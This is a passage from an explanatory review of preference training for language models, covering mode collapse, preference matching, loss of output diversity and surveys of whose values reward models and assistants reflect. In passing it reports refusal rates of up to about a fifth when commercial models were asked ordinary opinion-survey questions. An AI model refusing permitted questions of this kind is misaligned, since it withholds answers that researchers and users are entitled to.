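Actual policies may be less extreme. The effect of β depends on the size of the reward gaps, which real reward models often underestimate. The model that Zhang and colleagues trained on every vote in MultiPref had a confidence of only 66% on disputed pairs. At that confidence and β = 0.1, the less favoured answer would still appear only about once in 760 times. Developers may also stop training before the policy reaches the optimum, which leaves it closer to the reference model.

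Researchers disagree about which part of the objective causes mode collapse. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the KL penalty, because a single coefficient controls both how varied the policy's answers are and how close the policy stays to the reference model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the maximisation of average reward, which the penalty counteracts. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents the penalty as a protection against collapse, because it keeps some probability on every answer the reference model can give.

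These claims are consistent. With no penalty, a policy would always give the top-scoring answer, even if only 51% of annotators preferred it. A penalty keeps other answers possible, but an answer with a probability of one in a million is of no practical use to the low-income students. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen et al., 2026) adds that, under common settings, the policy that is optimal for the objective is itself concentrated, so a better optimisation algorithm wouldn't help.

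### Preference collapse and preference matching

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, introduced the term preference collapse for when minority preferences have almost no effect on a policy. They stress that this can happen even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. They focus mainly on the reference model. If it gives one of two answers almost no probability, the trained policy will too, unless the reward gap is very large compared with β. Replacing the KL divergence with other measures from the same mathematical family doesn't remove this dependence on the reference model.

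To see how uneven reference models are, the researchers generated two answers to each prompt with Llama-2-7B and with OPT-1.3B, an older open model from Meta. The reference model usually gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. The researchers suspect that length is partly responsible, since a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and shrinks with every token added.

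The result is weaker evidence about opinions than it seems, because an answer in these formulas is one exact string of words. A long explanation of the Pell Grant might have a tiny probability in any one wording but be likely overall, because the model can word it in thousands of ways. If every wording earned the same reward, the table's percentages would apply to the whole group of wordings, and we could infer little about the balance between two views from the imbalance between two single strings.

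As a correction, Xiao and colleagues propose preference matching, which replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for variety:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\, r(y) - \log \pi(y) \,\big] \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi(y) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(y')}}$$

The average of $-\log \pi(y)$ is the policy's entropy, which measures how spread out its answers are. With this regulariser, the policy in the grant example would mention the grant exactly 20% of the time, whatever the reference model did. The researchers prove that no other regulariser of its kind has this property, except those that differ only by added terms that don't affect the optimum.

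The pure version failed on real text because most possible strings of tokens are gibberish, and without a reference model nothing reliably keeps the policy away from them. Perplexity, which is lower when text is easier to predict, was about 2,344 for OPT-1.3B, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. The researchers therefore used the entropy bonus only for text that the reference model gives at least a set probability, and kept a KL penalty for the rest.

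They tested this conditional version using a public set of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. They mainly measured how far the policy's relative probabilities for two answers diverged from the reward model's preferences. At the best threshold for each setting, the divergence fell by 13% to 41%. The 41% drop was for OPT-1.3B, from 1.16 to 0.68. For Llama-2-7B, the best result was a drop from 2.23 to 1.57.

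However, Xiao and colleagues measured lower entropy than under standard RLHF in every setting they report. For Llama-2-7B at β = 1 and a middle threshold, it was 0.79 instead of 1.05, and the answers were more than twice as long. So the method brought the policy closer to the reward model without making its output more varied. They suggest that the threshold may have concentrated the policy on likely text.

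Preference matching can undo the exaggeration that comes from optimisation, but it matches the reward model rather than people directly, so it keeps the ranking that the Borda rule produced. In the colour example, it would still name red most often, although most of the five people rank blue first.

Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but split the KL penalty into two parts with separate strengths, α for entropy and β for staying close to the reference. The optimal odds become

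$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\right)^{\beta/\alpha} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

With α = 1 and β = 0.1, an even reference gives the grant answer its 20%. A reference that mentions the grant 99% of the time gives it 28%, and one that mentions it 1% of the time gives it 14%. In tests on Mistral-7B, an open-weight model, this method produced more variety at a given level of quality than DPO with a higher sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. Quality still fell eventually, and the best results came from values of α between those for standard training and full proportionality.

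### Whether answers should match the shares

On many questions, matching the split among annotators would be a mistake. If 80% of annotators recognise the correct dose of a drug, a policy that matched them would give a wrong dose one time in five. If 5% preferred an answer that explains how to make a weapon, the policy would give that answer to one in 20 people who asked. Xiao and colleagues accept this, and want matching only where the response depends on opinion or taste.

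Disagreement in the data may also come from error rather than differences of opinion. Slocum and colleagues note that much of the disagreement in Anthropic's comparisons is probably random error, and if so, favouring the majority removes noise.

Even where preferences really differ, answering in proportion to them gives the minority limited help, because the policy has no information about who is asking. The college chatbot would mention the grant to a random fifth of its users, so only a fifth of the low-income students would see it, along with a fifth of the users who don't want it. 68% of users would get the answer they prefer, compared with 80% if the chatbot never mentioned the grant. With the stakes assumed earlier, average utility would rise by 0.24, compared with 1.2 if the chatbot always mentioned it.

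Proportionality is easier to defend as a fair procedure. Following one randomly chosen person's preference gives everyone an equal chance of deciding. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences under such a rule, if people's utilities depend on an answer's features in a simple additive way. The rule also respects unanimous preferences. But a user who asks about inequality once would get one randomly chosen policy and might mistake it for the model's considered view.

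A single answer that explains all four policies and who supports them would usually serve that user better. If the model gave that answer every time, its answers would show almost no variety. Low variety across repeated answers therefore does not by itself show that a model leaves out minority views.

### Evidence of a narrower range

For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and gave 100 of them to more than 70 language models. The main analysis covers 25 models, which answered each of the 100 requests 50 times. The researchers converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measured how similar they were, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers,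 with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote an identical motto for a page about success and wealth.

These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar people's answers would be. Jiang and colleagues compared them with scores for answers to unrelated requests, which fall between 0.1 and 0.2, but they say this only gives a sense of the scale. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used a stricter baseline, pairs of answers that give different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' same-request pairs did so two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but less than the original comparison suggests.

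Schaeffer and colleagues also took 750 answers from 15 newer models and labelled what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. People have used that metaphor since Heraclitus, so the models may have collapsed to a single answer or may be writing what people would. The team tried to collect human answers to settle such questions, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

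*Artificial Hivemind* describes finished models, so it can't show that preference training made them alike. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) comes closer to showing this by comparing each base model with its released instruction-tuned version, which has the same architecture and pretraining. The tuned models wrote less varied stories beginning "Once upon a time", and the loss of variety mostly grew with model size.

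*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) examined the stages of training separately. The study used Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released a copy after each stage, and collected 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks. The Think version is trained to write out its reasoning before answering, the Instruct version answers directly, and the RL-Zero versions skip supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The table shows how much the variety of meaning among the answers changed, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

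| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety came before any preference training. DPO removed a lot of variety from Instruct but little from Think, which already had little. Even Instruct's 23-point drop doesn't directly measure pooled human disagreement, because Olmo 3's preference pairs came largely from language models rather than annotators. The RL-Zero result shows that reinforcement learning doesn't have to reduce variety much, though the RL-Zero versions solved only 50–61% of a set of school mathematics problems on the first try, compared with 93% for Think.

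Other studies differ on which stage of training reduces variety and by how much, which seems to depend on the model, the data and the task. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites research by Robert Kirk and colleagues in which RLHF made summaries less varied but did not meaningfully change variety in instruction following.

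### Fewer errors, narrower style and narrower opinion

Some loss of variety occurs only because the model makes fewer mistakes. A base model that gets a sum wrong in eight different ways gives more varied answers than a trained model that gets it right every time. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured variety again among correct answers only, on six tasks that software can check. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so fewer mistakes explained only a small part of it. The figure was 57–64% in mathematics, 38% on one programming test and under 10% on another.

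Creative writing has no wrong answers to remove. When Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO-trained model for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative, it kept reusing the same name for the doctor and the same family relationship. Olmo 3's stories became more varied in vocabulary but more alike in content, so counting distinct words would not have revealed the change. An AI judge rated the tuned models' stories above the base model's more than 97% of the time. Readers who want one good story may not mind the narrowing, but it matters to a teacher whose whole class uses the same model.

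There is less evidence on opinion. On prompts from PRISM, many of which concern values or controversial topics, the Think version's answers lost 78% of their variety in meaning. Yet in a separate test, its answers still often contradicted one another, more so than Instruct's. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether Think's contradictions reflect different points of view or incoherence, or which perspectives either version lost.

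Skobelev and colleagues compared four small instruction-tuned models with human respondents to three large surveys of social and political attitudes, measuring how often two independent answers to the same question matched. For three of the models, matches were typically 1.6 to 2.9 times as common as among people. After enough supervised fine-tuning on survey responses, all four models came close to the human rate. This is good evidence that the three models gave too narrow a range of survey answers before this fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that preference training was the cause.

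### Familiar text, training data and decoding

Annotators can narrow a model without disagreeing about anything. Skobelev and colleagues describe a finding by Zhang et al. (2025), a different team from the one behind *Diverging Preferences*, that annotators tend to favour text that a base model finds likely, even when the answers are equally correct. The optimal policy amplifies this taste. Suppose it adds $a \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ to an answer's reward, where $a$ is its strength. The policy is then proportional to

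$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1 + a/\beta}\; e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

If $a$ and $\beta$ are both 0.1, training squares the reference probabilities. Two equally good answers that the reference model gives 80% and 20% of the time end up at 94% and 6%, although no group of annotators has outvoted another. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't help, since the reward model would only learn the taste more accurately.

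Supervised data can have the same effect. Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's early loss to fine-tuning on reasoning written by only two other models. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's frequent use of lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

Decoding settings, which control how a program picks each word from the model's probabilities, can then hide what is left of the minority's answer. A common setting called top-p keeps the most likely next words until their probabilities reach a chosen total, and drops the rest. Suppose the trained policy gives the minority's answer to a yes-or-no question 5.9% of the time. If the total is 90%, the majority's answer reaches it alone, at 94.1%, and the minority's never appears. Lowering another setting, the temperature, makes the more likely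 words even more likely. At 0.6, the value in the Olmo 3 study, an 80/20 choice between two words becomes 91/9. But Karouzos and colleagues used the same settings before and after training, so decoding alone can't explain the losses they found.

Users can recover some variety by changing the prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes asking a model for several answers with a probability for each, then drawing one at random. Schaeffer and colleagues found that five rewordings of a request for a metaphor, such as telling the model that it is a poet who avoids clichés, made the answers measurably more varied across 12 topics and 15 models. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. But the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, so part of the added variety may have been in the wording.

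## Which values reward models and assistants express

A model that gives everyone nearly the same answer may still give the answer most people would. To find out whose views a model's answers resemble, researchers ask it survey questions and compare its replies with people's. They also have reward models score possible replies to such questions, and they classify the values that appear in real conversations. Some results seem to contradict one another, partly because the methods measure different things.

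### Comparing a model's answers with a survey

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues set the pattern for much of this research in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). They turned Pew Research Center opinion surveys into OpinionQA, a set of questions paired with the answers of 60 American demographic groups. Ryan, Held and Yang looked beyond the United States in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024). The models of those years are out of date, but researchers still use versions of the method.

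Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, applied it to ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4. They used 47 questions from the European Social Survey on subjects such as trust, climate change, income differences and gay rights, which 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel had answered in 2023 and 2024. They asked each model every question 20 times and kept its most common answer. The agreement between person $p$ and model $m$ is then

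$$A_{p,m} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{|a_{p,q} - a_{m,q}|}{R_q}\right)$$

Here $Q$ is the set of questions, $a_{p,q}$ and $a_{m,q}$ are the numbers that the person and the model chose for question $q$, and $R_q$ is the number of options. If a person picks 2 on a five-point scale and the model picks 4, they score 0.6 on that question. Identical answers score 1, and answers at opposite ends of that scale get the lowest possible score, 0.2.

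Under this formula, a model can score high on agreement with people by answering cautiously. If people's answers are spread evenly over five options, a model that always picks the middle one scores 0.76, while a model that always picks "agree strongly" scores 0.60. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral's large model tended to choose midpoints, and they had the two highest scores of the ten models. The table shows five of the models, with scores for the questions that all ten answered.

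| Model | Refusals | Questions with the same answer every time | Agreement with Europeans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.6% | 54% | 0.581 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.5% | 77% | 0.703 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 73% | 0.745 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 1.2% | 15% | 0.608 |
| Mistral, large model | 0.8% | 66% | 0.708 |

Refusals also affect what a score means. To compare the models on equal terms, Wightman and colleagues left out eight questions, most of them about controversial topics or particular institutions. If a model refuses to answer whether gay couples should be allowed to adopt but answers whether most people can be trusted, its score will reflect only its answer on trust, even though the adoption question might have separated it much more clearly from some groups.

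Some researchers avoid this problem by forcing a choice. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* has current models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, choose between two people, companies or countries at a time, and builds a ranking from thousands of these choices. It records a tie if the model refuses or if its choice changes when the options swap places. Forced choices can reveal a slight but steady preference that a model would never mention in conversation. But like annotators' comparisons, they don't measure how strong the preference is.

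Evidence on the effect of wording is mixed. *Левые, либертарианцы, противники евгеники* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes a test in which 16 leading models took the Political Compass, an online political quiz, dozens of times. Reordering and rewording the questions hardly changed the results. However, *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) reported that earlier models often refused such questions or gave inconsistent answers, partly because of small changes in format. The answers of the models in the table still vary a lot when the prompt stays the same. DeepSeek V4 gave the same answer all 20 times to only 15% of the questions.

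Han and Liu, in *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, tested GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama models on 260 items from the World Values Survey in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. The answers clustered more by language than by model. Wightman and colleagues asked all their questions in English, so their scores may not hold for a Bulgarian who talks to the same model in Bulgarian.

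### Survey opinions in reward models

A reward model can't refuse a question, because it gives a score to any text it receives. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, used this to measure the opinions of seven open reward models, which she ran in 2024. She gave each model a survey question with one of its possible answers, recorded the score, and repeated this for the other answers. She then converted the scores into shares:

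$$D_M(c \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{r(q,c')}}$$

Here $r(q,c)$ is the reward for answer $c$ to question $q$, and the sum covers all the possible answers. For the 493 questions in OpinionQA, whose answers have a natural order, Elle compared these shares with the shares of a demographic group:

$$A = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{W\big(D_M(q),\, D_G(q)\big)}{N_q - 1}\right)$$

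$D_G(q)$ is the group's distribution of answers and $N_q$ is the number of options. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move, and how many steps along the scale, to turn one distribution into the other. A score of 1 means the two distributions are identical. For PRISM, where the choices have no natural order, she used a different distance.

Agreement with PRISM's participants as a whole ranged from 0.732 for a reward model called Beaver to 0.930 for the larger of two Pythia models. A reward model can score high without favouring any opinion. Suppose people split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% over four ordered answers. A reward model that gives all four the same reward would score 0.83. One that strongly prefers the most popular answer would score only 0.67, even though only this model has learned which answer people like best. The distance that Elle used for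 PRISM also favours models that give similar rewards to every answer.

The overall level of agreement depended mainly on the reward model, but the order of the groups was fairly similar across models. Elle measured this similarity with a rank correlation, which is 1 when the groups are in the same order for two models and 0 when the orders are unrelated. In OpinionQA, the correlation averaged 0.67 across all groups and was higher for income groups (0.91), political parties (0.83) and age groups (0.80). People with incomes under $30,000 were among the best matched, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views were among the worst. Elle writes that the models agreed best with people from the American South with less formal education.

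That last finding is less secure than the overall correlation suggests. The correlation between the models' rankings was much lower for education groups (0.42) and regions (0.45). For PRISM, the correlations for individual traits ranged from 0.08 to 0.66.

The order of the groups may also depend partly on how much the members of each group disagree with one another. A reward model that gives four answers nearly equal scores would almost perfectly match a group whose members split evenly among them. The same model would score only about 0.70 for a group in which 70% chose the first answer and 10% chose each of the others. Several reward models could therefore rank the groups similarly because their scores were all fairly even, without sharing any opinions. This would fit the low position of people with extreme views, who probably agree with one another more often. Elle didn't test this explanation,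 which would require comparing each reward model with one that scores every answer equally.

Elle also tested whether reward models match a group's preferences better when the prompt describes the group. She added a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a question and reply that named the group. The effects were small, and most models matched the groups better without the added text. The annotator's identity is hidden context in ordinary training, but adding it to the prompt afterwards doesn't give a reward model the group's preferences.

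She tested formatting on only one question, about whether robots or computers will take over the respondent's work. The ranking of the answers stayed much the same when she changed their order, labels and layout. We can't tell from this whether the rankings would be equally stable for questions about abortion or immigration.

### Political statements, dialects and single words

Reward models can also score text from sources other than surveys. For *On the Relationship Between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay, Brannon and colleagues used TwinViews, a collection of paired left-leaning and right-leaning statements. Pairs suit reward models because only differences between rewards have meaning. But the two statements should be similar in length, style and factual accuracy, or the difference in reward may have little to do with politics. Elle cites this research among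 the evidence that reward models can learn social biases from misleading patterns in preference data.

Reward models can also favour one way of speaking over another. Elle cites *Rejected Dialects* (2025), in which Mire and colleagues report biases against African American Language in reward models. This differs from disagreeing with a group's opinions, because the same view could get different scores depending on how it is expressed.

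Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) searched for values more exhaustively in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They used ten open reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies held about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, including pieces of words and computer code.

Two reward models from the same developer scored words quite differently. The first gave its highest scores to words like "love", "wonder" and "hope", while the second ranked "freedom" first, with "opportunity" and "discovery" near the top. The first model's lowest scores went mostly to slurs and words for violence, and the second model's went mostly to fragments of code. Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals".

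Christian and colleagues compared the reward models' rankings with those from EloEverything, a website where people choose which of two things they rank higher. Its 12,515 users had made about 1.8 million choices among some 7,500 items. The users ranked "Black people" around 200th, while the reward models ranked it around 6,600th on average. The users ranked "Human sexual activity" 45th, compared with about 5,900th for the models. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are in the same order, averaged 0.29 between the users and a reward model and 0.55 between two reward models.

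The researchers suspect that the low scores for identity groups are a side effect of training for harmlessness. If words for a group appear mostly in offensive answers that annotators rejected, a reward model could learn to penalise the words themselves. This explanation fits well with the results of a search for the short token sequences with the lowest rewards, which included the word "Jews" both when the question was about the greatest thing ever and when it was about the worst. A reward model that simply ranked Jews low should have given the word a higher score as an answer to the second question.

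But a one-word answer leaves out important context, so a reward model that gives "homosexuals" a low score here might still prefer an answer that defends gay rights to one that attacks them. Scores can also depend on things unrelated to values. Common words tended to score higher than rare ones, even after the researchers accounted for how positive the words were. And EloEverything's users chose to take part, so they don't represent the public.

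In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) scored full conversations instead. They had GPT-4 Turbo label Anthropic's public comparisons for 19 features, such as harmlessness, helpfulness and eloquence, and estimated how much each feature changed the reward when the others stayed the same. They compared two versions of a small open reward model, one trained without these comparisons and one with them. Harmlessness lowered the reward by 0.85 points in the first version and raised it by 2.09 points in the second. The reward for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

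In 26% of the pairs, even the second version preferred the answer that the annotator had rejected. Some of those pairs may have doubtful labels, since Anthropic's researchers often disagreed with the crowdworkers. GPT-4 Turbo's labels also often contradicted the annotator's choice on the pairs that the reward model got wrong. Revel and colleagues therefore show that the reward model favoured harmlessness as GPT-4 Turbo labelled it, which may differ from what the annotators meant by the word.

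The opinions that reward models score highly don't translate directly into an assistant's answers. Elle argues that two reward models with the same preference rankings would lead to the same language model. That holds for a policy that always picks the highest-reward answer, but with a KL penalty the policy also depends on how far apart the rewards are and on the reference model. Researchers therefore have to test the assistant itself to learn what answers users receive.

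### Current assistants and the World Values Survey

In June 2026, The Economist asked 25 advanced models questions from the World Values Survey and placed them on the survey's cultural map, which runs from traditional to secular values on one axis and from survival to self-expression on the other. Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026), an Italian account of the results, reports that the models were often more secular than the average respondent in any country surveyed, and more concerned with the environment and civil rights.

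All but one of the 25 models were on the self-expression side. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash went further than Sweden, which Il Post describes as the country most attentive to social and environmental issues. The exception was Talkie, a model trained on texts published before 1931. It gave more conservative answers than the others but was less traditional than the countries of Latin America and Africa. No model reflected those countries' values.

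The map summarizes only ten indicators. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists them as happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, the acceptability of homosexuality, abortion, national pride, personal autonomy, and "post-materialism", which means prioritizing goals such as free expression over economic and physical security. Some of these make little sense for a language model. It has no nationality and has never signed a petition, so its answers on those topics must be guesses at what a person would say or descriptions of a character. Questions about abortion and homosexuality are closer to what users might ask.

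A country's position on the map is also an average. Many Swedes must be further from the centre than that average, so a model beyond it may still give answers that plenty of Swedes would give. The notable finding, as in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, is that the models are clustered more closely than people are.

Developers' nationality seems to make little difference. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) finds that US values persist in Chinese models. Mediafax's *ChatGPT are o orientare politică vizibilă*, a Romanian news article, reports that Chinese models avoid or limit answers on subjects such as Taiwanese independence and the events in Tiananmen Square, but that many give progressive answers on civil rights, same-sex marriage and gun control.

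Users may not get more local values by writing in their own language. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, compared one model's moral judgments in several languages with data from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. The model's judgments changed with the language, but they didn't preserve the moral differences between countries. This is compatible with Han and Liu's finding that language matters more than the choice of model, because a model's answers can change a great deal between English and Chinese without coming closer to what people in China think.

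### Whether the models lean left

*Amazing, They All Lean Left* (Neuman, Coleman and colleagues, 2025) describes a consistent liberal orientation in the ethical and political answers of most commercial models. Antipov reports that 15 of the 16 models given the Political Compass test consistently landed on the left. But *Forskare* (Karlgren, 2026), a Swedish news report, describes a Chalmers University of Technology study that placed five of six models in the political middle. The headline calls them supporters of the Centre Party.

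These results can all be true, because each test puts the middle in a different place. A model in the middle of Swedish politics could easily be much more liberal than the world average, given where Sweden lies on the cultural map. The Political Compass has its own centre, which its designers chose and which needn't match the average opinion of any country. It also has no neutral option, so a model that would otherwise give a neutral answer has to pick a side.

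According to Mediafax, The Washington Post found that OpenAI's models most often gave answers close to the positions of the US Democratic Party, while Claude and Gemini gave more balanced answers that presented several points of view. This fits Claude Opus 4.7's preference for midpoints on the European questions, though the tests used different questions and perhaps different versions of Claude. A single label such as "left-leaning" is hard to apply because a model can decline to take sides on an open question and still lean one way when a survey makes it choose.

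The liberal results are harder to square with Elle's finding that reward models agree best with less-educated Southerners. Wightman and colleagues found the opposite pattern for education among Europeans, where the commercial assistants were closer to people with more of it, especially those with doctorates. Several differences between the studies could explain this:

- Elle tested open reward models from 2023 and 2024, and there is no evidence that they helped to train the commercial assistants in the other studies.
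- OpinionQA includes many questions about subjects like science and personal relationships. A reward model could be close to a group on most of these and still disagree with it about abortion or taxes.
- Elle compared whole distributions of answers, which may favour groups whose members disagree with one another. The political tests measured which side of a centre line a model was on.
- Less-educated Southerners aren't all conservative, and closeness to them doesn't put a model on the right.

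The evidence that current assistants lean liberal or secular is stronger than the evidence that reward models lean toward the views of Southerners or less-educated people. Several tests of many recent models found the lean in assistants, while the reward models' rankings of education groups and regions agreed only weakly with one another. But a fair test of whether reward models and assistants differ would use the same questions for a reward model and the assistant its developers trained with it.

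### Values in real conversations

People rarely ask a chatbot survey questions, such as how much it trusts the European Parliament on a scale from 0 to 10. Wightman and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice answers are an imperfect substitute for values and may not reflect how a model behaves in ordinary use. *Values in the Wild* (2025), a study by Anthropic, instead looked for values in Claude's conversations with users. The study defines a value as any consideration that an answer appears to put forward, such as accessibility or historical accuracy.

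The researchers found thousands of such values and sorted them into five broad categories: practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal. Epistemic values, such as accuracy, concern knowledge. Practical and epistemic values together made up more than half of the values Claude expressed. Many of the specific values matched the broad aims of Claude's training. Accessibility is a form of helpfulness, the welfare of elderly people fits harmlessness, and historical accuracy fits honesty.

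This resembles what Obi and colleagues found in their audit of Anthropic's comparison data, where information seeking and knowledge were the most common categories. The similarity may arise because people mostly ask chatbots for information and help with tasks, and a good answer to a question about a spreadsheet rarely needs to mention justice.

Claude's values also depended on the task. "Healthy boundaries" came up unusually often when users wanted relationship advice, and "human agency" when they asked about the ethics of technology. The researchers found these links by checking whether a value appeared with a task more often than it would if the two were unrelated. Neither an average over all conversations nor a position on a two-dimensional map can show these differences.

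Unlike a survey, the method covers what users really ask, but no group of people answered the same requests, so it can't show whose values the answers resemble. A relationship counsellor in Lagos and one in Stockholm might both recommend healthy boundaries but mean different things. Users also choose the topics, so if Claude rarely expresses a view on abortion, that might be because it avoids the subject or because few people raise it.

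Researchers could use this method to learn more about particular groups if they sent the same everyday requests to a model and to people from many backgrounds, then compared the values in the replies. One request might ask how to tell parents about a planned marriage outside their religion. The comparison would keep the realism of conversations and add the human baseline that surveys provide.

### Groups far from the models

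Religious people are the clearest case. In Wightman and colleagues' results, the more religious people were, the less the models tended to agree with them. Muslims were 0.035 points below average on the agreement score, further below than any other demographic group. Protestants were above average, and the gap between them and Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians, at the other end, was 0.051. Elle's reward models also matched some religious groups poorly, and in The Economist's test, no model was close to the values of the more traditional countries of Latin America and Africa.

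These gaps are fairly small. On a five-point question, a gap of 0.035 means that one group's answers were about a sixth of a step further from the model's on average. The largest gap between countries was 0.090, or nearly half a step, between Sweden, which scored highest, and Bulgaria, which scored lowest. But an average over all the questions can hide larger gaps on a few of them. Wightman and colleagues suggest that religious respondents scored lower partly because of questions about gender equality and gay rights, on which most models either supported equal rights or refused to answer.

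The results for income and education are less consistent. In Europe, the models were closer to people who felt financially secure, with a gap of 0.039 between those who found it easiest and hardest to live on their household income. Unemployed people and those who didn't feel part of their country's ethnic majority also matched the models less closely than average. In Elle's American data, however, people with low incomes were among the best matched. Europeans who lived on farms or in the countryside were closer to the models than people in big cities, which doesn't fit the idea that models simply reflect the views of an urban elite. The results for young and old people varied by model.

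Country matters separately from these traits. When Wightman and colleagues reweighted each country's respondents to give every country a similar mix of age, education, religion and other characteristics, the differences between countries hardly shrank. Where a person lived explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in agreement, depending on the model. Balkan and Baltic countries were among the furthest from the models, and Scandinavian and central European countries were among the closest.

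So a developer who wanted to reduce the gap for Muslims couldn't assume that the same change to a model would work in both Sweden and Bulgaria. These surveys also can't show whether recruiting more Muslim annotators would have narrowed the gap.

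## How much of a model's values comes from the pooled comparisons

The makeup of the annotator pool could explain why Muslims agree less with current models, but so could other causes. The pretraining text may contain relatively little writing by Muslims. The people who wrote the supervised examples may have preferred secular answers. The developer may have told annotators to favour support for equal rights, regardless of their own views. Or many Muslims may have taken part, but the pooling rule may have let the other annotators outvote them.

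### Why a finished model can't show the cause

All of these influences affect the same probabilities. Suppose a trained policy gives a secular answer 80% of the time and a religious one 20% of the time. With a KL coefficient of 1, the values in each row of this table produce that 80/20 split.

| Reference model gives the secular answer | Annotators who prefer it | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | Every vote kept |
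| 80% | 50% | Every vote kept |
| 94% | 20% | Every vote kept |
| 50% | 71% | Majority of three |

In the third row, most annotators preferred the religious answer, but their preferences didn't outweigh the reference model's strong secular lean. A developer who saw only the survey result might recruit more religious annotators, even though the annotators didn't cause the trained model's secular answers.

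Comparing finished models doesn't help much in working out how far the pooled comparisons shaped their values, because the models usually differ in many ways at once. Elle found that overall agreement with people depended mainly on the reward model, but we can't tell from this whether the base model, the comparisons or the training method made the difference. To find a cause, researchers have to train models that differ in only one respect.

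### Values from the base model

Pretraining affects the policy through both the reference model and the reward model, which usually starts out as a language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied pretraining's effect on reward models to explain why one model in the earlier single-word tests had favoured "love" and another "freedom". The developer had trained both on the same preference data, but had built the first on Google's Gemma and the second on Meta's Llama.

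The researchers tested ten open reward models with 54 versions of the question about the greatest or worst thing ever. They used a list of words that psychologists sort into agency words, such as "success", which concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "friends", which concern relationships. For the greatest thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. On average, the Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words among their ten top-scoring words, while the Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. For the worst thing, the differences in ranking were reversed.

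Llama and Gemma already differed in this way before they were trained as reward models. Even the versions with only pretraining differed in the probabilities they gave to the two kinds of words, and in the same direction as the reward models.

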